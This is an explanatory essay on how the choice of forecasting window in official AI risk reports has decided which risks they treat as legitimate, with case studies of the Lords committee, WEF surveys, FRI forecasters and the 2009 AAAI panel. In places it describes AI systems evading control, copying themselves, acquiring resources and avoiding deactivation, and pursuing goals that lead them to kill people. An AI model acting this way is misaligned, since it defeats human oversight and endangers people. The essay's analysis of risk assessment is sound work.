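# How the choice of forecasting horizon has decided which AI risks official reports treat as legitimate

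## Forecasting horizons, mandates and boundary-work

A forecasting horizon is the period ahead that a risk assessment covers, such as three years or "to 2030". Since 2009 expert panels, governments and, more recently, companies have published assessments of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and for each one, someone had to decide how far ahead to look. The decision matters most for the gravest risks, such as human extinction, because many people who worry about them expect them to come from systems that do not exist yet. A short horizon can exclude such a risk before anyone has weighed the evidence for it.

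In February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's Parliament, published *Large language models and generative AI*, a report on the kind of AI that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee called it "almost certain" that existential risks would not appear within three years. The executive summary also says that wider concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated".

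The first sentence covers three years, so anyone can check it in February 2027. The second sets no time limit on the concerns, so an event in 2045 would count against it. Someone who expects no such event before 2040 agrees completely with the first sentence but is still a target of the second. The second follows from the first only with a further assumption, such as that the danger stays remote after the three years or that nobody needs to act on it yet. The committee partly filled this gap by also judging it "highly likely" that the risks would not appear within a decade, but that forecast covers a limited period too.

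### Scope limits and verdicts

A mandate is a panel or committee's instructions on what to examine and over what period. The Lords inquiry's mandate, published on UK Parliament's page *Large language models*, was to examine what needs to happen "over the next 1–3 years". A scope limit is a statement that a report does not examine something, and it doesn't indicate whether that thing is likely. In a session that UK Parliament transcribed, the committee's chair opened the hearings by announcing that members would concentrate on the next three years. This was a scope limit, so it made no factual claim that anyone could dispute.

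A verdict is a statement about how likely or how serious a risk is. It can be wrong, so it needs evidence. Both Lords sentences are verdicts, one covering three years and the other open-ended. A quick test for sorting such statements is whether they would still hold if the feared event happened the day after the window closed. A scope limit would, and so would a verdict confined to the window, but a verdict such as "exaggerated" would not.

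Every assessment needs a scope. A committee has limited time and a small staff, and if it tried to examine every harm at every date, it would produce little that a minister could use. Evidence about the next few years is also usually better than evidence about later ones. Scope limits can also leave out present-day harms. In the preface to his 2018 research agenda on AI governance, Allan Dafoe states that it concentrates on extreme risks from advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, cite the preface as a good example, though they would have liked Dafoe to explain the choice more fully. The agenda should not be read as a finding that biased hiring software is harmless. Likewise, a panel can reasonably look only three years ahead, but readers would be wrong to treat its silence about year ten as a finding about that year.

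Authors also set very different thresholds for words that describe severity. Existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Lords committee described it as a global threat to human life, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the term mainly for extinction. Catastrophic risk means a risk of very large harm. The Lords set the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets it at harm affecting about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

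Cumulative probability is the chance that an event happens at least once before a given date. Lead time is the time between the decision to take a protective measure and its effect. A risk register is a government's list of risks, which officials score by likelihood and impact over a fixed period. British officials call some long-running challenges "chronic risks" and handle them separately from sudden emergencies.

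### Boundary-work

A forecasting window can be a practical limit, but it can also mark which subjects a serious body discusses. Sociologists call the second use boundary-work, meaning the ways experts separate legitimate knowledge and speakers from illegitimate ones. The term goes back to Thomas Gieryn and to an old puzzle about what separates science from everything else. The philosopher Karl Popper had answered that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it. By the early 1980s, a number of scholars thought that this and every other criterion had failed. Yet people draw the line all the time, as Gieryn (1983) pointed out in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Schools teach chemistry and leave out alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Gieryn proposed to study how people do this. In his definition, scientists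 do boundary-work when they attribute selected characteristics to science, such as its methods or values, to build a social boundary that marks some other activity as non-science.

Gieryn's main example was John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted public money and university places for science. Tyndall described science differently depending on whether his rival was the Church or the engineers. Against the Church, he presented it as useful and empirical. During a dispute in the 1870s, he encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for one selected hospital and investigators would compare its death rates before and after, though nobody ever ran it. Against the engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs had won them great prestige without much help from universities, he presented science as theoretical, concerned with unseen causes and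 valuable apart from any practical use. The two descriptions conflict, but Gieryn did not think either was a fiction. He thought science has both sides and Tyndall emphasized whichever helped him against the rival he was facing.

The second case is a quarrel in early 19th-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal character. Anatomists and their allies wanted it out of science. William Hamilton, a philosopher, tested a claim by the phrenologist George Combe that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men, and he found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He invited the public to judge by looking at nature for themselves, while Hamilton wanted trained anatomists to decide. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science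 would not let him form a section for phrenology.

Gieryn's third case is from 1982, when officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences distinguished sharply between basic research at universities and its technological applications, and argued that controls on basic research were pointless. The panel blurred that distinction elsewhere in the same document, when it wanted to remind legislators how much technology depends on basic research.

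Gieryn used these cases to distinguish three purposes of boundary-work. The first is expansion, in which a profession claims ground that another holds, as Tyndall did. The second is monopolisation, in which insiders exclude rivals with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", as the anatomists did. The third is the protection of autonomy, in which a profession blames outsiders for unwelcome consequences, as in the Academy's report. Later scholars applied the idea to official advice. According to a passage on the website STS Infrastructures, Jasanoff's 1990 work studied how scientists and regulatory agencies divide "scientific" tasks from "political" ones. Most official reports on AI come from a similar setting.

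Boundary-work in the AI debate often appeals to realism, admitting or dismissing a risk by calling it plausible, credible, unrealistic or science fiction. For example, *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in which claims without testable hypotheses are "religious speculation rather than science", and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is one of them. The argument combines Popper's criterion with Tyndall's favourite contrast, between science and religion. A similar dispute took place in nanotechnology in 2003, in a public exchange between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that the quarrel entrenched a caricature of the field, and that its members missed a chance to press together for responsible development.

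Showing that someone did boundary-work does not prove that the excluded claim is true. Combe liked to compare himself to Galileo, whom the experts of the day had also rejected, but the anatomists were right to reject phrenology's claims about bumps on the skull (even if physiological psychology later absorbed a few ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall). Boundary-work does not imply dishonesty either. Gieryn wrote that no one could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of "bad faith".

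Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, according to *AI going rogue?* (2026), a notice from Human-IST, a research institute in Fribourg. Andreessen's premise can therefore be boundary-work and still be a fair complaint about part of the literature, but it cannot settle the matter by itself. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science, so anyone who calls a risk unscientific still has to argue from the evidence.

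### What "near-term" and "long-term" carry with them

A date looks like the most neutral limit a panel could choose. In discussions of AI it has seldom been only a date. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote their paper, collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" issues and found that the two words ran together four separate matters:

- capabilities, meaning whether the concern is about today's systems or much more advanced ones;
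- impacts, meaning whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future;
- certainty, meaning how well people understand the issue and how speculative it is;
- extremity, meaning how large the harm would be.

Each of the four is a matter of degree. Only the first two concern time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat the other two as reasons people have for choosing what to work on. Individual authors switched between them. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described longer-term concerns as "less certain", which makes uncertainty part of the meaning of "longer-term".

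Grouping the four dimensions together makes some sense because, as Prunkl and Whittlestone concede, anyone who wants to study the largest harms will probably have to accept more speculation. But the dimensions fail to align often enough to matter, and some risks don't fit the usual labels of near-term and long-term. An algorithm already in use can entrench an injustice that lasts for generations, which combines present capability with distant impact. A harm can also be both severe and close at hand.

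The bundle also produces bad arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could threaten human existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed they would come soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom differed over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem then, which a survey about dates could not settle. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a different argument in his well-known remark that he does not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted that anyone could work productively on so remote a problem, only partly because it was distant in time.

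A report can make a risk seem implausible without anyone intending it. A committee picks a three-year window for practical reasons, and a risk that depends on more advanced systems falls outside it. Readers already associate "long-term" with "speculative", so they take the omission as a judgement that the risk is implausible, although the committee may never have examined the evidence. How strong that evidence is remains a separate dispute, which moving the window by five years would not settle. For example, Stix and Maas note that some people treat failures in present-day systems as small-scale proof of the trouble that advanced systems would cause, while others call the extrapolation unwarranted.

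"Long-term" has no fixed length either. In testimony to the US Senate, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divided the risks into three periods: roughly the next year, one to three years, and everything over three years. The last period includes misaligned artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities and the wrong goals). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adopts the same periods, but Prunkl and Whittlestone called five to ten years the "medium term". A three-year window would exclude everything in Amodei's last period.

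Discussions of AI risk still conflate how severe, how distant and how speculative a risk is, despite criticism of the habit. Swoboda, Prunkl and colleagues noted that Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on existential risk, had used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" ones. They also found loose usage on the other side, including an article by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that appears to treat "catastrophic risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. A table in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) has a single row for misaligned superintelligence, with the entries "Hypothetical", "5-10+ years" and "None observed".

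In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African AI policy, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) cite Prunkl and Whittlestone's warning but still define "structural" risks as longer-term, harder to manage and tied to more capable systems. However, they write that while governments short of money may reasonably postpone risks that seem "uncertain or distant", dependence on foreign technology is a longer-term risk that is building up now.

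Reports can sort risks by evidence instead of by date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) follows an international scientific report in placing loss of control among risks with "unclear but growing evidence", alongside AI-enabled hacking and large effects on employment. Readers can disagree with this classification, but it is openly a judgement about evidence.

### Five questions to ask of a report

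Prunkl and Whittlestone advised specifying which dimension one means and stating the assumptions behind one's priorities. That advice and the distinction between scope limits and verdicts lead to five questions about an official report on AI risk.

1. What window did the report cover? Some authors give a number of years. Others write "foreseeable" or "long-term", and the reader has to work out the length.
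2. Who set the window? A minister or legislature may fix it in the mandate, in which case the authors may have had little say. Authors who chose it themselves owe readers a reason.
3. What did the authors write about risks outside the window? They may have written nothing, or pointed to another body's work, or passed judgement.
4. Was that a scope limit or a verdict? A verdict on what lies beyond the window needs evidence from beyond the window.
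5. Who objected, and to what? A critic may accept every statement about the next three years and object only to the choice of three years.

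## How a cut-off date changes a risk's probability, rank and urgency

An event is at least as likely to happen within ten years as within three. As the window lengthens, the probability rises faster for some kinds of risk than for others, and a short window mostly excludes risks whose probability rises late.

### A hazard with a constant yearly chance

Take a hazard that has the same chance, p, of striking every year, regardless of what happened the year before. Large volcanic eruptions are roughly like this. The chance of escaping it for one year is 1 − p. The chance of escaping it for T years in a row is 1 − p multiplied by itself T times, so the cumulative probability of at least one strike is:

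1 − (1 − p)^T

If the probability of an eruption is 0.5% each year, the probability of at least one is about 1.5% over 3 years, 4.9% over 10 years and 22% over 50. Multiplying the annual probability by the number of years gives almost the same answer over short periods but too high a figure over long ones (25% over 50 years), because it counts a period with two eruptions twice.

Suppose a government lists only risks with at least a 5% chance of occurring. The volcano would narrowly miss the list with a ten-year window and make it with a fifty-year one, although it is equally dangerous in both cases. This distortion is easy to undo, because anyone who knows the three-year probability can work out the annual probability, p, and use it to calculate the probability for any other period.

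### A hazard that waits for a capability

Many of the most serious AI risks depend on systems more capable than today's, so their yearly chance stays near zero until somebody builds such a system and may then jump. The chance of catastrophe by a given date is the chance that the capability arrives by that date multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once it has arrived.

The table below uses invented figures for a capability that has a 5% chance of arriving by year 3, a 40% chance by year 10 and an 80% chance by year 25. If it arrives, there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe promptly follows. The last two columns give constant hazards for comparison.

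| Window | Capability has arrived | Catastrophe from it | Constant hazard, 0.5% a year | Constant hazard, 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 40% | 4% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 25 years | 80% | 8% | 11.8% | 4.9% |

A register that lists only risks with a probability of at least 1% would exclude the AI catastrophe over the three-year window but include it over either of the longer ones. Extending the window from three years to ten makes the catastrophe eight times as likely, while the probability of the constant hazards only slightly more than triples.

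The ranking can change too. Over three years, the AI catastrophe is a little less likely than the hazard with a yearly chance of 0.2%, but over ten years it is twice as likely. A ranking based on the three-year figures would therefore be wrong for anyone planning a decade ahead.

A reader can't work out the longer-term figures from the three-year figure alone, as they could for the volcano. Scaling up the three-year figure of 0.5% at a constant yearly chance gives about 1.7% over ten years, but the model gives 4%. To work out the ten-year figure, the reader needs to know when the capability is likely to arrive, and a report that stops at year 3 doesn't need to include that.

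The product assumes that the 10% is the same whenever the capability arrives and that catastrophe follows without delay. Both assumptions are open to doubt. The 10% might be lower if the capability came late, because people would have had longer to prepare, and the long-window figures would then be too high. If catastrophe came five years after arrival, the three-year figure would be zero and the ten-year figure would count only arrivals in the first five years.

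The inputs are also guesses, and multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star could reasonably answer one in six, while someone asked whether a star could come up might answer four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly this kind of ignorance rather than randomness, so ordinary probabilities are not always the best tool.

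If a panel could say only that the chance of arrival within three years was between 2% and 30%, the chance of catastrophe would be between 0.2% and 3%, a range that includes the 1% threshold. The panel would have to decide whether its register should list only risks it believed in or also those it couldn't rule out, and that choice could matter as much as the length of the window.

### When protection takes longer than the window

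A government cannot tell when to start work on a hazard from its probability alone, even if that probability is accurate. If a hazard will arrive in ten years and protection takes eight years to put in place, officials who act only on hazards within a three-year window will finish five years too late.

Suppose a hazard will arrive in year 10, protection against it takes eight years to prepare, and planners consider only the next three years. To finish in time, they would have to start in year 2, but the hazard isn't on their list then because their window reaches only to year 5. It enters the window in year 7. They start at once, and the protection is ready in year 15, five years after the hazard arrived.

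In general, let H be the year of the hazard, L the lead time and W the length of the window. The latest safe start is year H − L. The officials start in year H − W and finish in year H − W + L, which is L − W years too late. This delay does not depend on H, so the officials would be just as late for a hazard forty years away as for one ten years away. Infrequent reviews make the delay longer. If the officials looked ahead only in years 0, 3, 6 and 9, the review in year 6 would cover only the years up to year 9 and miss the hazard, and the protection would not be ready until year 17.

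A cut-off date makes preparation start too late only if preparation takes longer than the forecasting window and nothing else prompts anyone to begin. A committee with a three-year window does not cause this delay if another body looks further ahead and has the power to act.

Some protections can be put in place quickly. If regulators could order a company to withdraw a dangerous system within a month, they could safely wait until the danger was close. Other protections also reduce present risks. Better computer security would help against today's criminals as well as a future AI system, so a government might pay for it even if it considered no risks beyond year 3.

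A stronger objection is that the example gives officials a known date. In practice, experts disagree about when, or whether, dangerous capabilities will arrive. Officials who started work on every hazard that somebody expected in ten years would fund many protections against hazards that came much later or never. They might also prepare for the wrong thing, since a safeguard designed for one kind of AI system can be useless for its successor. Waiting brings better information, and in the example officials can wait two years before any further delay would make the eight-year project finish late.

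Uncertainty about the date isn't always a reason to wait. A hazard that experts expect in year 10 might come in year 6, and a protection that takes eight years to build would then be two years late even if work started now. Officials need to compare the lead time with the range of possible dates. A three-year forecasting window is ample if the protection takes six months, but if it takes eight years, they need a longer window or a separate rule for slow projects.

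### Cut-offs and discounting

Someone might defend a short window by arguing that people reasonably care less about distant harms than near ones. Economists commonly represent that preference by discounting, which gives a harm slightly less weight for every year it lies ahead. At 3% a year, a harm in year t has a weight of 1/1.03^t, which is 92% of full weight in year 3, 89% in year 4, 74% in year 10 and 48% in year 25.

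A three-year cut-off gives full weight to a harm on the last day of year 3 and none to the same harm a day later. No constant discount rate can imitate this. A rate high enough to reduce the weight of year 4 to 1%, about 216% a year, would also reduce the weight of year 3 to about 3%, while the cut-off counts year 3 in full.

The invented AI risk has an 8% probability over 25 years, with 0.5 percentage points in the first three years, 3.5 in years 4 to 10 and 4 in years 11 to 25. If each portion falls entirely in the last year of its period, where discounting reduces it most, a 3% discount rate leaves about 5 of the 8 points. A 10% rate, which most people would already consider steep, leaves about 2.1. The three-year cut-off leaves 0.5, about a quarter of what remains at the 10% rate.

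Cut-offs do have practical advantages. Forecasts generally get worse with distance, and discounting needs an estimate for every future year, including years for which nobody has good evidence. A single window also lets officials score and compare floods, pandemics and cyberattacks without arguing about the right discount rate. And a cut-off gives later harms zero weight only within one document. If officials assign those harms to another process, as the British government does with chronic risks, the government's total effort may not fall sharply at any date.

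A preference for the present can therefore justify giving year 10 less weight than year 3. Giving year 10 no weight requires a different argument, such as that there is no usable evidence about it or that somebody else is dealing with it.

### The same respondents at two years and ten

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed about 1,300 people from business, universities, government, international organisations and civil society in August and September 2025. Respondents scored the likely severity of each of 33 global risks from 1 to 7, first over two years and then over ten. The Forum averaged the scores and ranked the risks for each period.

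"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" scored 3.50 over two years and ranked 30th, one place below shortages of talent and labour. Over ten years it scored 5.28 and ranked 5th. This was the largest rise in rank of any risk, followed by biodiversity loss, which rose from 26th to 2nd. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and tariffs, fell from 1st to 19th.

AI's rank at each horizon has been fairly stable across editions of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*. Over two years, it ranked 29th in the 2024 edition and 31st in the 2025 edition, in which the Forum warned against complacency because AI was changing so fast. Over ten years, it ranked 6th in 2025 and 5th in 2026. The end of the two-year window moved from 2026 to 2028 between the 2024 and 2026 editions, but AI stayed near the bottom of the short-term list. Respondents seem to have kept expecting most of the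 trouble to come a few years further on.

However, the survey can't confirm the probability calculations for capability-dependent risks, because respondents rated severity, not probability. It also defines AI risk broadly, to cover any negative consequence for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so a respondent who gave AI a 7 may have been thinking of unemployment.

The World Economic Forum suggested that AI harms ranked low in the short term either because respondents saw them as still relatively distant or because they counted them as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation ranked 2nd over two years, and AI produces a good deal of it, so distance in time may not be the main reason. If the second explanation is right, part of the jump from 30th to 5th comes from how the Forum divided up its list.

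The wording of the question also affected AI's rank. When the Forum asked respondents to name the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% chose AI, which put it 8th, up from outside the top ten in the previous year's survey. AI therefore ranked higher for the coming year than for the next two. This can happen because a risk that alarms a small group can rank well in a count of first choices even when respondents who aren't worried lower its average score. In a separate survey of more than 11,000 business leaders, the Forum asked for the five biggest threats to the respondent's own country over two years. AI came first in three countries and reached the top five in 20.

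Still, the horizon affected what the Forum wrote about. It chose six themes for detailed chapters, three with a two-year horizon and three with a ten-year one, and put AI in the second group. In the AI chapter, the Forum called loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat to societies" and described how it could happen gradually, as AI agents take over functions from people. The Forum also made a version of the lead-time argument about jobs, warning that each year without policy action widens the gap between the technology and the workforce and makes it costlier to close. It added that AI with much more general capabilities might leave months instead of years to adapt education and social protection. AI ranked 30th out of 33 risks over two years, so an edition confined to that horizon would have had little reason to include any of this.

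### Worried and sceptical forecasters

Averages over a thousand people don't show why individuals disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find out through adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views work together. Each side must show that it can describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

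The researchers recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics had each put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and two were specialists. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

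The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the human population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

At the start, the median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 0.1%. After eight weeks, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Even that small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

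A participant then suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over much longer periods. The researchers grouped extinction caused by AI with two less extreme outcomes, in which AI halves the human population or drives average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median estimates of the probability that at least one of these would happen were as follows.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
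|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

Over a thousand years, the two groups appear to disagree only moderately about the risk. The worried group expected nearly all of it this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. One sceptic, whom the researchers called James, said the answer would be very different for the 22nd century or later. A report that stopped at 2100 would therefore cover most of the risk the worried group expected and perhaps a fifth of what the sceptics expected.

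These comparisons don't establish that the groups disagreed only about timing, because the researchers changed the outcome as well as the period between the first and the last. The worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times as high for the wider set of outcomes by the same date. Extending the period to 3023 reduced the ratio to 1.3. By this measure, including milder outcomes narrowed the gap more than extending the period did.

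In percentage points, however, all the narrowing came from the longer period. The gap was about 20 points for existential catastrophe, 27 for the larger set of outcomes by 2100, and 10 for that set over the thousand years. Timing clearly explains a good part of the dispute over whether AI will ever do enormous harm. It is less clear that timing explains the dispute over extinction, because the figures for later centuries also cover milder outcomes.

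Applying the two-part formula for capability-dependent risks suggests that the groups disagreed almost entirely about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. The researchers defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's estimate of existential catastrophe by its estimate of arrival gives a chance of catastrophe, once powerful AI exists, of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. The calculation is crude, since it combines medians from separate questions and assumes that weaker AI could not cause the catastrophe.

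Timing is a large part of the disagreement when the question concerns a more demanding capability. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". The sceptics thought the step from very capable AI to dominant AI would take centuries, while the worried group thought it could be quick. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do, slow progress in robotics or a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely. The groups also disagreed about matters that had little to do with dates, such as how likely an AI system is to develop goals that lead it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger.

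The sceptics gave low probabilities but were still concerned. One said that a 1% risk was a high risk. Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 can still agree that a risk is urgent if the lower estimate is above their threshold for action. A short forecasting window can prevent that agreement by bringing the lower estimate below the threshold.

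The researchers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the results don't measure how common either view is. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody has shown they can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and many participants had little confidence in their own numbers.

The study mainly aimed to find events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer, with limited success. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The researchers calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The expected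 effect was small partly because the sceptics were so sure the answer would be no. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

A few quiet years would therefore not settle the argument about 2100 for most of the participants. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, leaves open how far to trust a group's forecasts for the rest of the century if that group proves right about 2030.

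## Expert panels and the White House, 2009–2016

Between 2009 and 2016, three American groups considered, among many other topics, whether people might lose control of advanced AI. A panel of AI researchers was told to consider the long term, a Stanford panel had to look fifteen years ahead, and a White House committee had no fixed window. All three recommended concentrating on nearer problems. The AI researchers thought the danger was unlikely, and the Stanford panel thought it was not imminent and probably not possible. The White House committee argued that current policy should be much the same even if the danger was real.

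### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest major scientific society. He commissioned a panel on the future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Grosz and Stone (2018) recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that he asked its members to explore "the potential long-term societal influences of AI advances", an instruction that did not specify how far ahead to look.

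The web page for AAAI's study, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both later argued publicly against worrying about superhuman AI. The participants worked in three subgroups, on long-term concerns, shorter-term challenges, and ethical and legal issues. After several months of emails and phone calls, most of them met in February 2009 at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

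In an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook the ordinary uses of AI. They described the "panel of experts" as "overall skeptical" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Horvitz and Selman's example of a utopian was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote of a coming "technological singularity", and their examples of pessimism were popular novels and films about runaway robots. They named no scientist who shared the pessimists' concern, although Horvitz acknowledged five years later that scientists had raised it. This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, because it sorts claims partly by who makes them.

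The interim report contains no probability, no date and no technical argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. The closest it comes to a reason is the field's slow pace. Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, but they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and had paused some of their research, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own scientists often found the pace disappointing. Slow progress is a good reason not to hurry, but a weaker reason to think that an intelligence explosion will never happen, which is what a panel with a long-term mandate had to consider.

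The subgroup on long-term concerns suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". It did not say over what period those outcomes were unlikely. The panel's mandate had not restricted it to the near term, so the recommendation to focus there was its own.

The panel did leave the subject open to research. Its members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the behavior of complex computer systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. This is somewhat at odds with the plan to reassure the public. People can reasonably study an event they think unlikely, but they cannot be very sure how likely something is before they define it.

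The panel was also willing to prepare for some threats that nobody had seen. Its subgroup on shorter-term challenges imagined malicious software that would learn about people over a long period and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, yet they recommended defensive research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Criminals and computer viruses already existed, so imagining this threat took less extrapolation than imagining a machine that escapes human control.

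In July 2009, before the interim report came out, the *New York Times* conveyed a different message in a story about the panel headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

Selman, the panel's co-chair, later recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the members had wanted careful study but felt "no high urgency for immediate action". He said warnings about risk had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

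Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that assumed perceptual information would somehow be available. Once perception started to work, they could apply those methods to the real world. Much of the improvement came from neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on them, and Selman noted that the field had not predicted their success.

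This undermines the 2009 panel's reassurance, which rested mainly on the slow pace of progress, but it does not show that the panel was wrong about the probability of an intelligence explosion. Selman reported that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but he found no consensus on what to do about it. He favoured built-in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour, which is close to the verification research the panel had already endorsed.

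Horvitz's summary of the findings also changed. His slides for a talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), listed "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the panel's longer-term findings. The panel could be sceptical overall and still include dissenters, but readers of the interim report would have learned much more about the scepticism than about the differences.

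### A hundred-year study with a fifteen-year window

Horvitz wanted more panels to follow the AAAI one, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which he and his wife Mary endowed, according to the technology news site GeekWire. A standing committee oversees the study and recruits a new panel of experts about every five years, for at least a century. Nine of the 25 AAAI participants took part in the first round, four on the seven-member committee and five on the 17-member panel.

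In *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that set out the study's aims, Horvitz (2014) wanted the study to provide "a long gaze into the future". He listed 18 possible topics, including loss of control of AI systems, which he treated as an open question. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. He thought studies might show that they were infeasible or suggest how to make them less likely. He wanted the fears investigated even though he expected the harm from delays in using beneficial AI to keep outweighing the concerns about it, and he wrote that "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

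The first panel's instructions were much narrower. In the summer of 2015, the standing committee asked it to identify likely advances in AI over the next fifteen years and their effects on daily life in a typical North American city. Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, later explained that the committee had expected to spend several years planning but shortened the schedule because AI was entering daily life so quickly. They said the committee chose cities because many AI technologies would come together there, and North America because the panel had no time to consider the variety of cities around the world. They gave no particular reason for the fifteen years.

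A hundred-year study can reasonably start with a fifteen-year window, since later panels can examine later years. This would be a problem only if every panel looked just fifteen years ahead and some protection took longer than that to prepare.

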